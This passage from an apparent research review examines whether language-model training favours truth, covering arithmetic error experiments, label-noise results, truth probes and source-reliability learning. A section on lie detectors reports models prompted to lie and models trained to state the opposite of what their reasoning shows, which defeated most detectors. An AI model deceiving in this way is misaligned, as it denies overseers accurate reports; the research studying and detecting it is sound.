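The 44% share is weaker evidence of a preference for falsehood than it seems. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the table selected. The overall share fell below half because the models also gave some probability to the other wrong answers on the list. They may have given the correct answer less probability without moving towards the false system. The result for the coherent rule supports this reading, because that rule is also fully predictable but the share stays at 50%. Krestnikov kept only ratios of probabilities and deleted the models, so the saved data are not enough to test it. The random and learnable versions also used different problems, which may not have been equally hard to learn.

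The small advantage over random errors may depend partly on the network's design. A 413-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 design had a correct share of 51.2%, hardly distinguishable from the baseline, while a Qwen3 model of nearly the same size had 56.8%. All the models in this test were trained on less than half of their corpus, and most of the largest ones were trained only twice per condition. Even the largest are far smaller than the models behind chatbots.

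### The compression argument

The experiments grew out of an argument that links truth to compression. A model's predictions can be used to compress text. A suitable code can store a token to which the model gave probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so a lower loss means a shorter file. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best account of some data is the one that minimises the combined length of the account and the data encoded with it.

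Krestnikov applied this to a corpus with a correct system T₁ and a false system T₂. The total length is

$$L(T_1) + L(T_2) + L(\{z_i\}) + \sum_i L(a_i \mid T_{z_i})$$

The first two terms are the lengths of the two systems. The third is the length of the record of which system produced each answer, written zᵢ for answer i, and the last is the length of the encoded answers once the system is known. The correct rules of algebra are short and cover every problem, while random errors have no short description, so a learner that minimises description length should put more probability on the correct answers. A coherent false rule is about as short as a correct one, so it should do equally well.

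The results broadly fit these two predictions, although those for random errors fit only when the models were large enough. But Krestnikov found in two kinds of test that the preference did not grow as the false system became more complicated, which it should have done if description length were the cause.

One test replaced the single false rule with up to ten, chosen at random for each problem. As the number of false rules rose from one to ten, the correct share in the smallest models fell from 47.9% to 38.7%, although the argument predicted a rise. Pair accuracy rose by 32 points because adding rules left each wrong answer with a smaller portion of the probability.

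The other test used false rules with 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. Comparing the correct answer with only the wrong answer in the corpus would have shown a steady rise from 55.6% to 71.8%. In both tests, the apparent support for the compression argument came from how the measure handled multiple errors.

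Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe. The current version also drops the first version's claims that coherent errors push the model below chance, a result caused by length, and that the preference for truth appears at every model size. The title still calls truth a compression artifact, but the text now presents compression as a motivation for the experiments rather than a cause they have shown.

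The second test also produced an exception to the result for coherent errors. A false rule with one constant is simple and consistent, yet the correct share was above half at every size, ranging from 55.6% to 63.0%. Krestnikov does not know which property of the rule caused this. Most of the false rules tested tied with the truth, but other kinds of rule might behave differently.

Falsehoods in real texts also tend to have consequences that conflict with other texts. In another variant, Krestnikov added steps that checked the results of coherent false rules against other calculations. Pair accuracy rose from about 50% without the checks to 70.9% in the smallest models and 60.5% in the largest. These figures are only suggestive, because Krestnikov did not calculate the correct share for this variant.

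### When wrong answers outnumber right ones

A coherent falsehood that ties with the truth when both are equally common should win when it is more common. Krestnikov's smallest models preferred a false rule in 72% of pairs when 60% of the training solutions followed it, in 85% when 70% did, and in 90% when 80% did.

Pair accuracy measures only which answer gets the higher probability, so these numbers don't show that the models exaggerated the majority. A model that matched the training frequencies exactly would give the false answer 60% probability on every problem and so prefer it in every pair. The real models preferred it less often because their estimates varied from one problem to the next.

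It takes far more random errors to have the same effect. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on corpora with one, two or four different random errors for each correct solution. The comparison below uses the correct solutions' share of the data as the baseline and includes only solutions of equal length.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Baseline | Correct share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 57.3% |
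| 2 | 33.3% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 31.4% |

The models favoured the correct answer more than its share of the data would predict, even when errors outnumbered it four to one. There were only two models for each ratio, and Krestnikov takes the results to mean that the preference did not shrink as errors became more common, not that it grew.

### Why networks tolerate so many random errors

The finding that scattered errors do relatively little harm predates today's language models. In image classification, where a model learns to sort pictures into categories, wrong labels in the training data are called label noise. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled image. The network still recognised 91% of new digits.

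The arithmetic is the same as in the pairwise test. Each image has one correct label and 100 random ones, and a random label is correct one time in ten. About 11 of the 101 labels are therefore right, while each of the nine wrong digits appears about 10 times. This small lead is enough because a classifier outputs only its top choice. During training, the updates from the wrong labels largely cancel out, leaving a small net update towards the right one.

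More generally, suppose there are K categories, a share η of the labels is wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the other categories. The right label stays the most common as long as

$$1-\eta > \frac{\eta}{K-1}, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad \eta < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

For ten categories, the limit is 90%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that certain deep networks can reach the best possible accuracy at any noise level below this limit, given unlimited data. With two categories, the limit falls to 50%, because every error gives the same wrong answer.

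With limited data, errors still matter because the model needs more correct examples to reach the same accuracy. In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correctly labelled digits when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. When they concentrated the errors on particular wrong digits, accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread errors until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

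A model that only matches the frequencies in its training text would tolerate random errors just as well, provided it always gives its most probable answer. Label-noise results are therefore not evidence that training favours statements because they are true. As in the 90/10 example, the benefit disappears if the model samples its answers from its predicted probabilities.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, then simulated 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors about the rest. After further training on paragraphs by these experts, GPT-2 answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, where a model always takes its most probable token. At temperature 1, where it draws tokens according to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'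 20%.

The model's probabilities were the same in both cases. Each expert was usually wrong, but the experts agreed only when they were right, and taking the model's top answer works like a vote among them. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that even a model trained on a single expert who sometimes answers at random can outperform that expert at a low enough temperature.

Following the majority answer fails when the experts share a misconception. Abreu and colleagues found that a model could still outperform its sources if people wrote mostly about the subjects they knew, because correct answers would then be more common on each subject.

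Random errors can also obscure a rule that a network has learned. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock with 113 positions. They replaced up to 80% of the training answers with random ones. The networks were large enough to memorise the wrong answers, and memorising them interfered with the networks' answers to new problems.

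The networks still contained the correct rule. Networks that learn modular addition tend to represent numbers as waves, and when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit of the network, accuracy on new problems was nearly perfect even when 80% of the training answers were wrong. Such clean separation may be special to arithmetic, where researchers know what form the solution takes, but it shows that a network can answer poorly even when it has learned the rule.

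Early in training, the networks also fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones, which is consistent with improbable answers producing larger gradients. With more training, a network comes to favour correct answers over scattered errors on new problems, because the correct answers all support the same rule, while learning a scattered error helps it predict only that error.

### Systematic errors beyond mathematics

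Several recent experiments suggest that consistent errors do more damage than scattered ones in other tasks too. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) tested a model that picks an answer from a list, such as which department should handle a customer's message. Trained on clean labels, the model had an accuracy of 86.9%. Replacing 20% of the labels with random wrong ones lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. When the replacement for a given label was instead always the same easily confused alternative, accuracy fell by 7.4 points, nearly as much as the 8.7 points lost with 40% random errors.

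In both cases 80% of the labels were correct, so a model with unlimited data would have clearly favoured the right answer. The extra damage came from having fewer than 3,000 examples. Khan and Misri ran each noisy condition only once. They also did not test an unrelated wrong label in place of the easily confused one, so the wrong labels may have done more harm because they were plausible, because they agreed with each other, or both.

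The difference can be even larger in post-training, though the mechanism is different. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with an automatic checker that sometimes makes mistakes. Before this training, one model, OLMo, solved 16.2% of its problems on the first try. It reached 89.7% when the checker accepted a random 20% of wrong answers, but only 50.8% when the checker accepted every answer within a broad margin of error.

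Consistent mistakes by the checker were not always harmful. OLMo still reached 93.0% when the checker rejected correct answers that contained a particular formatting symbol. A model can avoid a symbol without getting worse at mathematics, but a checker that consistently accepts nearly correct answers rewards the model for giving them. Pretraining attaches no such reward to a coherent falsehood, and the falsehood's influence is limited by how often it appears.

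In both of these studies, the model could in principle work out the right answer. For an isolated fact, such as where someone went to university, no rule favours one answer over the other. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, gave four language models further training on biographies of invented people. Of these people, 1,000 had two biographies that differed in one detail, either the university or the employer.

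They then tracked the models' predictions through the network's successive layers. In the largest GPT-2, uncertainty about the next token fell through the middle layers whether or not the biographies conflicted. From layer 40 of 48, it kept falling in a model that had seen only one biography per person, but rose again in the model that had seen both, as probability moved to the competing answers. The other three models showed the same pattern. The models had no basis for choosing between the two universities, because nothing connected either one to the rest of the corpus and neither was true.

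Most contradictions in real training data concern facts the model has already read a lot about. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 well-established facts. Each fact had one plausible false alternative, such as Marseille as the capital of France, and the texts ranged from encyclopedia entries to forum posts.

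| False texts in the additional training | Questions answered with the false alternative |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, up to about 64% |

When the new texts were split evenly between correct and false versions, about a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither, so correct answers were probably somewhat more common than false ones. That advantage could come from the models' original pretraining rather than a general preference for truth. Even when every new text was false, many answers did not repeat the falsehood.

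But the earlier knowledge gave only limited protection. When all the texts were false, the models' answers began to shift visibly toward the false claims after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens, compared with trillions in pretraining. The additional training consisted only of texts about these facts, so the false claims were far more concentrated than in an ordinary web corpus. Answers about common, concrete facts changed more than answers about specialised ones, although the models had presumably seen the common facts confirmed far more often. Churina and colleagues also found that a model tended to keep the correct answer for a long stretch of training and then switch quickly to the false one.

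## Why would a text predictor learn to tell true from false?

The experiments above mostly compare competing answers to the same question. In an ordinary corpus, the answer to a question is also relevant to other texts. This is the main reason to expect that lowering the loss over a whole corpus favours representing what is true.

### Many texts, one world

Alcock and Brown made the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic in June 1919, and the flight appears in many kinds of text, including newspaper reports from the time, biographies of Alcock, and announcements of centenary events in 2019. A model that represents who flew and when can use that information to predict all of them. If this doubles the probability of the right token at 1,000 places in the corpus, the total loss falls by 1,000 × ln 2, or 693 nats. The false belief that Lindbergh was first helps mainly on pages that repeat it,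 because most other things people write about Lindbergh, such as that he flew alone in 1927, are true.

In general form, the argument has four steps:

1. Most factual writing describes the same world.
2. True statements about that world fit together, so knowing some of them makes others easier to predict.
3. A model that represents the facts can therefore use one piece of stored information in many texts, while a false statement usually helps only with texts that repeat it.
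4. Training favours representations that lower the loss a lot for the space they take up in the network.

Each step holds only in part. Novels and horoscopes do not report on the world, although novels usually keep everyday facts, such as that water boils and letters take days to arrive. Many truths are isolated. The name of a ship's second mate, for example, may be relevant only to the text that prints it. And the false statements in a conspiracy theory with its own literature fit together, so the theory can be worth representing too. It is at a disadvantage only where its claims contradict other texts, as Krestnikov's variant with added checks suggested.

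Even where the argument works, it applies only to stored facts. Storing the fact that Alcock and Brown flew across the Atlantic in 1919 is different from detecting that a page naming Lindbergh is wrong. Detecting the error lowers the loss only if it helps the model predict the text that follows.

### Can a system that only predicts words track the truth?

Some critics think a text predictor cannot learn to tell true from false. Emily Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a language model strings words together without any model of the world, and called such systems "stochastic parrots". Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a base model only captures which words tend to follow which, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether the words are true.

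Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that this conclusion does not follow. An investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. Likewise, a system trained only to predict the next token may predict it better by keeping track of what is true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adds a comparison with evolution, which selects for reproductive success but still produced humans who track the truth in some domains. Goldstein and Levinstein, writing in *Philosophy of AI*, also reject the argument that a system that predicts words therefore has no representation of the world.

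The reply shows only that truth-tracking is possible, which is all Levinstein and Herrmann claim. They cite evolutionary models in which a creature benefits from misjudging the payoffs of an interaction, and others in which it does better to ignore its surroundings than to learn from them. Similarly, knowledge of the world hardly helps a language model predict a copyright notice. They conclude that whether a given model tracks the truth is largely an empirical question.

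Some philosophers also object that everything chatbots write is "bullshit", including the accurate parts. They use the word as Harry Frankfurt did, for speech produced without regard for its truth, such as that of a student bluffing about a book he has not read. They argue that if a chatbot has no intentions, it can't intend to convey the truth. If it does have intentions, these come from its design, which aims at text that passes for human writing. They accept that true sentences may be more likely continuations than false ones, since people are right more often than chance. But a good bluffer also says many true things, so accuracy alone doesn't show regard for the truth.

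Much of this is compatible with Levinstein and Herrmann's position. A model could represent a fact without being designed to output truths, just as a student can know the answer without caring whether he gives it. The two sides disagree about the further claim that such systems do not represent the world at all. That claim does not follow from what the systems were designed to do. This account of their purpose also fits a base model better than a chatbot, because developers often reward correct answers in post-training.

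Fisher (2024) takes a middle position in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*. She says a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. She argues that models can do this, but don't have to if they have suitable guardrails. Under her definition, whether a model bullshits depends partly on what happens inside it before it answers, which researchers can investigate.

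### Errors that a limited checker could find

A mathematical result in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) supports part of the case for next-token training. It concerns checkers, which are small programs that read the text so far and the next k tokens and either flag them or do not. A checker might flag algebra mistakes, for example. If it flags 2% of passages from the training distribution and 12% of the model's continuations, its advantage is the difference, 0.10.

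Any such advantage offers a way to lower the loss. Take the model's probability for each possible continuation and multiply it by e⁻ᵃ if the checker flags it, where a is the advantage. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. Flagged continuations become less likely, and Cao and Vempala prove that applying this to successive blocks of k tokens lowers the average next-token loss by at least

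$$\frac{a^2}{4k}$$

nats per token. The reasoning also runs backwards. If a model has the lowest loss possible at its size, and a slightly larger one would do hardly any better, then no small checker can have a noticeable advantage against it. Training needs no access to the checker.

With an advantage of 0.10 and a window of 100 tokens, the guaranteed saving is only 0.000025 nats per token, about a thousandth of what the false name added to the loss on the penicillin passage. The actual saving may be larger, but a model could have a very low loss and still make errors that a simple program would catch.

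The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest loss, and it covers recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a fixed amount of working memory forward. The necessary network size grows moderately with the window, but the bound on computing time grows faster than exponentially. Some heavy computation is hard to avoid, because an answer can take much longer to find than to check. For example, a checker can easily multiply two prime numbers to see whether they are the factors of a larger number, but finding the factors of a large number is, as far as anyone knows, very slow.

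The theorem's main limit on the question of truth is that it compares the model with its training data, so it limits the errors a model adds but not the errors it copies. Cao and Vempala's example is a corpus of mathematical derivations that a small network can check. If the derivations are correct, a large enough model trained to minimum loss will also write correct ones, apart from a small error rate. But if 10% of them contained mistakes, the theorem would guarantee a model that makes mistakes about 10% of the time. It also gives little protection for isolated facts, because a small checker cannot verify the second mate's name unless it has that name stored.

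### Why it helps to know that a text is false

To match a corpus that includes false text, a model has to predict falsehoods where they occur. It can do this better by inferring things about a text that the text never states. In Levinstein and Herrmann's example, a forecaster sees only the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, but she can predict later tosses better by estimating the bias from earlier ones.

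Language models make inferences of this kind. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with sequences of symbols from 40 artificial processes. Each process moves between hidden states that affect which symbol comes next. From the models' internal activity, the researchers could read off the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. These estimates closely matched the ideal calculation, with a best R² of 0.83 to 0.99 across models and processes, where 1 is a perfect match. When the researchers intervened on the part of the activity that carried the estimates, predictions stayed about as good as before, while control interventions made them much worse. The models therefore seem to use the estimates to make predictions.

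Whether a text is truthful can be a hidden state too. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear alongside true ones, and false statements alongside false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For instance, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat.

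They calculated how much a model could gain from this in a simple case. Each text makes two claims, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. In a share ρ of the texts, both answers are correct. In the rest, both are random picks from a list of |A| possible answers. The model has memorised the correct answers and has to predict the second one. It can either ignore the first claim or check it against what it has memorised. When |A| is large, the losses on the second answer are:

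| Text | Loss if the model ignores the first claim | Loss if the model checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | −log ρ | 0 |
| False | log \|A\| − log(1 − ρ) | log \|A\| |

Checking saves −log ρ on a truthful text and −log(1 − ρ) on a false one. Averaged over the corpus, the saving is the binary entropy of ρ:

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

| Share of truthful texts | Saving on the second answer (nats) | Saving (bits) |
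|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.056 | 0.08 |
| 99.9% | 0.008 | 0.01 |

The saving is largest when half the texts are false, and it disappears when all of them are true, because there is nothing to tell apart. When 90% are true, it equals the 0.325 nats that no model could remove in the 90/10 example. A model can remove that loss here because the first claim shows whether the text is true or false, whereas nothing earlier in the text hinted at the answer in that example. The only loss left comes from guessing among random answers.

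These figures assume that the two claims in a text are always both truthful or both random. To see whether falsehoods cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". Both mentions were certain-false in 0.090% of pairs from the same article, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

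This is weak support for the hypothesis. In labels of this type, "certain-false" means that the article says the event did not happen, as in "the minister did not resign", so an accurate article can contain many such mentions. The clustering is also too slight to reduce the loss much. Based on the published rates, knowing the label of one earlier mention would reduce the loss in predicting the next label by roughly 0.0002 nats, out of about 0.10. Several earlier mentions would help more. Clustering may also be stronger on the open web, where some sites specialise in false stories, but the news figures do not measure that.

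### How a small network learns the distinction

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained small Transformers on artificial texts of the two-claim form. The main experiments used a single layer, 512 subjects and 512 possible answers, with 99% of the texts truthful. The network learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts, it had memorised the facts and gave the correct second answer a probability of almost 1, even in false texts. After about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, its internal activity abruptly began to separate truthful texts from false ones. At about the same time, the probability it gave the correct answer in false texts fell.

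In a simplified version of the network, they could trace how it checks a claim. After reading a subject and an answer, the network combines four items, each with its own weight:

$$\text{stored answer for the subject} - \text{answer in the text} + \text{subject the answer belongs to} - \text{subject in the text}$$

With "France" and "Paris", the stored answer for France matches the stated answer, and the subject that Paris belongs to matches the stated subject, so the terms partly or wholly cancel. With "France" and "Rome", the differences Paris minus Rome and Italy minus France remain. The resulting list of numbers therefore has a smaller overall magnitude after a true claim than after a false one.

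The network then applies layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales its activity to a fixed size. After a true claim, the activity contains little besides the part that carries the next prediction, so rescaling enlarges that part and the network gives its memorised answer a high probability. After a false claim, leftover activity takes up much of the fixed size, and the probability stays spread across many answers. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in this simplified network, the normalisation step is what makes it possible to separate true claims from false ones with a weighted sum of the activity.

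The two phases also appeared with other numbers of layers and other shares of truthful texts. The separation took longer to develop with 99.9% truthful texts, and it did not appear in the fully trained networks when there were no false texts. Transformers of two to nine layers went through the same phases when trained on pairs of English sentences that were either both true or both false. Each of these models was trained on only one type of fact, such as where people worked, so the experiment does not show that a single signal would develop across all subjects.

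The lower loss in the second phase comes from predicting falsehoods better. Once the network has recognised a false claim, it gives less probability to the right answer for the next one. Training therefore rewards the network for representing the truth but, in a false context, discourages it from stating the truth.

In these experiments, the "true" answer for a subject is also only the one that appears most often with it in training. If 90% of the training texts about the first non-stop Atlantic flight named Lindbergh, the same mechanism would classify "Alcock", the correct answer, as false.

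### False context in a pretrained model

To see whether a full-sized model behaves similarly, Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B (8 billion parameters) on sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences of this type than after true ones, a difference of 1.52 nats.

A simple classifier could separate the true sentences from the false ones with over 95% accuracy, using only the model's internal activity in its middle or late layers. The researchers then took the average activity for true sentences, subtracted the average for false sentences, and added three times the difference to the activity in layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so the signal affects what the model predicts.

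The test is less informative about how the signal arose. The model may treat two wrong answers in a row as an exercise in giving wrong answers, and it could have learned to continue such patterns from text unrelated to truth. Ravfogel and colleagues present their small network as a proof of concept and do not expect large models to use exactly the same mechanism.

Nitish Joshi and colleagues proposed a related explanation in 2024, based on personas. As Ravfogel and colleagues describe it, a corpus contains many kinds of writer, some truthful and some not, and a model learns to imitate them. Truthful writers tend to write differently, for example in the formal style of an encyclopedia instead of the casual tone of social media, so a model can recognise a persona from its wording and continue the text as that persona would.

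In the artificial two-claim texts, wording doesn't indicate whether a claim is true, so the network has to compare the claim with what it has memorised. In real text, both wording and content can provide clues. Checking content probably takes longer to learn, since the model has to know the facts first, but it also works when wording doesn't help, as with a fabricated article in flawless encyclopedic prose. Whether it relies on wording or content, a model that predicts well will give worse answers when the text before a question resembles the work of an unreliable writer.

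### Reading truth from a model's internal activity

The classifier that Ravfogel and colleagues used on Llama is a probe, a small program that predicts some property of a text from a model's internal activity alone. If a probe can separate true statements from false ones, the activity must differ between them, but the difference may involve something other than truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested this on LLaMA 30B, an earlier Meta model. Following a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, they trained probes on labelled statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, and tested them on a subject left out of training. They then tested the probes on negated versions of the statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The ranges below cover three layers of the model.

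| Subject | Original statements | Negated statements, no negations in training | Negated statements, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

Most of the probes trained without negations did worse than chance, as if the word "not" weren't there. The probes in the last column were trained on the original statements about the same subject and negated statements about the other subject, and they still did only slightly better than chance.

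Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for a signal that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, with one high and one low. Their probes met these conditions almost perfectly but were right only 50 to 57% of the time, mostly because they had learned which sentence contained a negation.

Better training data might fix the problem with negation. Later work cited by Ravfogel and colleagues found that the truth signal can shift when a sentence contains a negation. A deeper difficulty is that other properties coincide with truth on almost any test set researchers can label with confidence. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". A probe that detected common belief rather than truth would pass most tests but fail on popular misconceptions,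 where next-token training is most likely to favour the wrong answer.

A probe can also extract information that the model does not use. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a man whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The man can make excellent forecasts by reversing his uncle's advice, but those forecasts are not what his uncle believes. Ravfogel and colleagues changed the internal signal in Llama and observed the effect on its output. Experiments like this address the objection better than accuracy scores do.

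Researchers have also asked why a probe sometimes gives the right answer when the model's output is wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70, while a probe of its internal activity favours "no". Some earlier studies had compared such cases to lying. Liu and colleagues examined these disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate than the models' outputs in every comparison, by margins ranging from under one point on general yes/no questions to about 20 points for GPT-J on true-or-false claims.

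Few of the disagreements resembled lying, meaning that the probe was confidently right while the output was confidently wrong. Only the true-or-false claims produced a significant number of these cases, and the probes also made many errors on those claims. More often, the model's output was confident where the probe was unsure, or each did better on different questions. Combining the two beat the probe alone in four of six tests, so the output contained some factual information that the probe had missed.

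The probes also did better partly because they, unlike the models, had been trained on questions with labelled answers. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its output became more accurate than the probe on two of the three question sets.

More recent work suggests that larger models have more consistent internal beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single underlying belief could account for a model's outputs. They found that describing highly capable models as having beliefs is useful, and that more capable models' outputs are generally easier to predict from an inferred belief. This is evidence on the empirical question Levinstein and Herrmann left open, although a consistent belief can still be false.

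Detecting those beliefs remains difficult. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. When a prompt led the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also used 13 models that had been trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning showed they believed. On these, every detector based on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning showed their beliefs.

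Personas also cause problems for probes. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. They tested eight existing probes on these responses, and many failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. Recognising the character doesn't help with that comparison, so the probe has to respond to the truth of each answer.

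## Which sources does a model learn to believe?

Recognising unreliable text helps a model predict what that text will claim next, and may also affect what the model learns. If a newspaper report and a forum post give different birthplaces for the same person, a model might learn to favour the newspaper's version even if it trains on both equally often. Style, spelling, a publisher's name or a web address can be a source cue, a feature that indicates how reliable a text is likely to be.

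### Conflicting biographies

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study and employer. For each person, five biographies stated the first set in one style, such as a newspaper report, and five stated the second set in another, such as a novel. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all the biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to short sentences stating each version of the facts.

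The scores below are the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the version from the first-named style. Each fact has only one competing version here, so 50% is a fair baseline, unlike in Krestnikov's tests with random errors.

| Styles compared | All five facts | Birth dates | Employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
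| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Correct over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 50.3% | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| Social media over novel | 50.2% | 52.9% | 45.8% |

The preference for formal and correctly spelled text is moderate, and much of it comes from birth dates. Without them, the first five averages fall to between 55% and 60%. The style of the test sentences made little difference. Even when they were written like a novel, the model still preferred the newspaper version to the novel version in 64.8% of pairs.

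The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in the Pythia family of open models, and the 6.9-billion-parameter version scored 77.3%. Two Chinese models showed the same preference on translated biographies, with scores of 57.2% and 60.1%.

These scores do not yet show that the model treats formal text as more reliable. When Li and colleagues trained the model on one style at a time, with no conflicting claims, it learned faster from newspaper and scientific text and answered more questions correctly in the end. A biography that opens with "Once upon a time" may state its facts less plainly, and misspelled words may be harder to learn from.

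### A source's record of agreement

To rule this out, they kept the wording the same except for an opening phrase, "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some of the people, extra biographies without a named source supported one group's version more often than the other's. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each group, so its only basis for favouring one was how often the extra biographies had supported that group's versions for other people.

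When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, the score stayed close to 50%. It rose as the support became more lopsided. The same thing happened when every biography cited the fictional "Global News" and the only cue was whether the volume number was below or above 1,000, so wording alone can't explain that result.

The original preference for newspapers over novels was also easy to change. It disappeared when both styles had equal support and reversed when support favored the novels nine to one. Li and colleagues conclude that a model learns which features of a text go with agreement across the corpus, then gives more weight to new claims that have those features. They showed this only in fine-tuning, so it is still an inference that pretraining creates the preference for formal text in the same way.

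None of the people existed, so neither version of a biography was true. The model was responding only to agreement among texts.

### Equal loss, unequal learning

A source's past reliability can also affect how much a model learns from later text from that source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024) by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and wrote "definitions" that linked each alias to a name. A definition might read "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that stands for the source and "xyz" is the alias. The two tags were random strings, so neither had any meaning at the start, unlike an explicit warning that a document is false.

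In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of aliases and on questions and answers about them. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a definition tagged reliable identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "queen". In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, some tagged reliable and others unreliable, so no answers confirmed or contradicted them.

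When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers followed the definitions with the reliable tag more often than the other definitions. The difference was small on ordinary questions and larger when they asked directly who an alias was. The training loss was practically the same for both kinds of definition, so two texts can be equally easy to predict and still affect a model's later answers differently.

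The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one. When asked directly who an alias was, it did better with definitions that carried a third, unfamiliar tag than with those that carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this result. When they combined the two stages into one, the reliable tag had the larger effect instead.

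A tag with a good enough record could outweigh direct evidence. In one variant, the reliable tag was right for 95% of the people in the first stage and the unreliable tag was wrong for 95%. The model absorbed the reliable tag's few wrong definitions, which the training questions contradicted, more than the unreliable tag's few right ones, which the questions supported. When each tag was right half the time, the model absorbed the definitions that matched the questions, regardless of tag.

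The main proposed explanation is that learning a definition improves answers about the same alias more when training on the definition and training on the question shift the network's internal numbers in similar directions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this similarity for aliases the model had not yet trained on and found that the first stage had increased it for the reliable tag. They don't know for certain what produces the similarity.

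They also suggest that the network stores definitions from the two sources in different places and learns to retrieve only the useful ones. The network probably does not use the tag when it answers, because probes of its internal activity could not identify which tag an alias had come with. The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. It also appeared weakly in a tiny model trained from scratch on an artificial number task, so it does not depend on earlier training on ordinary text.

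### Web addresses and other labels

Standard pretraining discards most information about where a page came from, which leaves style and content as the main cues. Developers can restore some of that information by placing metadata, such as a web address, before each document. Earlier experiments used a special token in a similar way to keep junk text from interfering with a model's knowledge.

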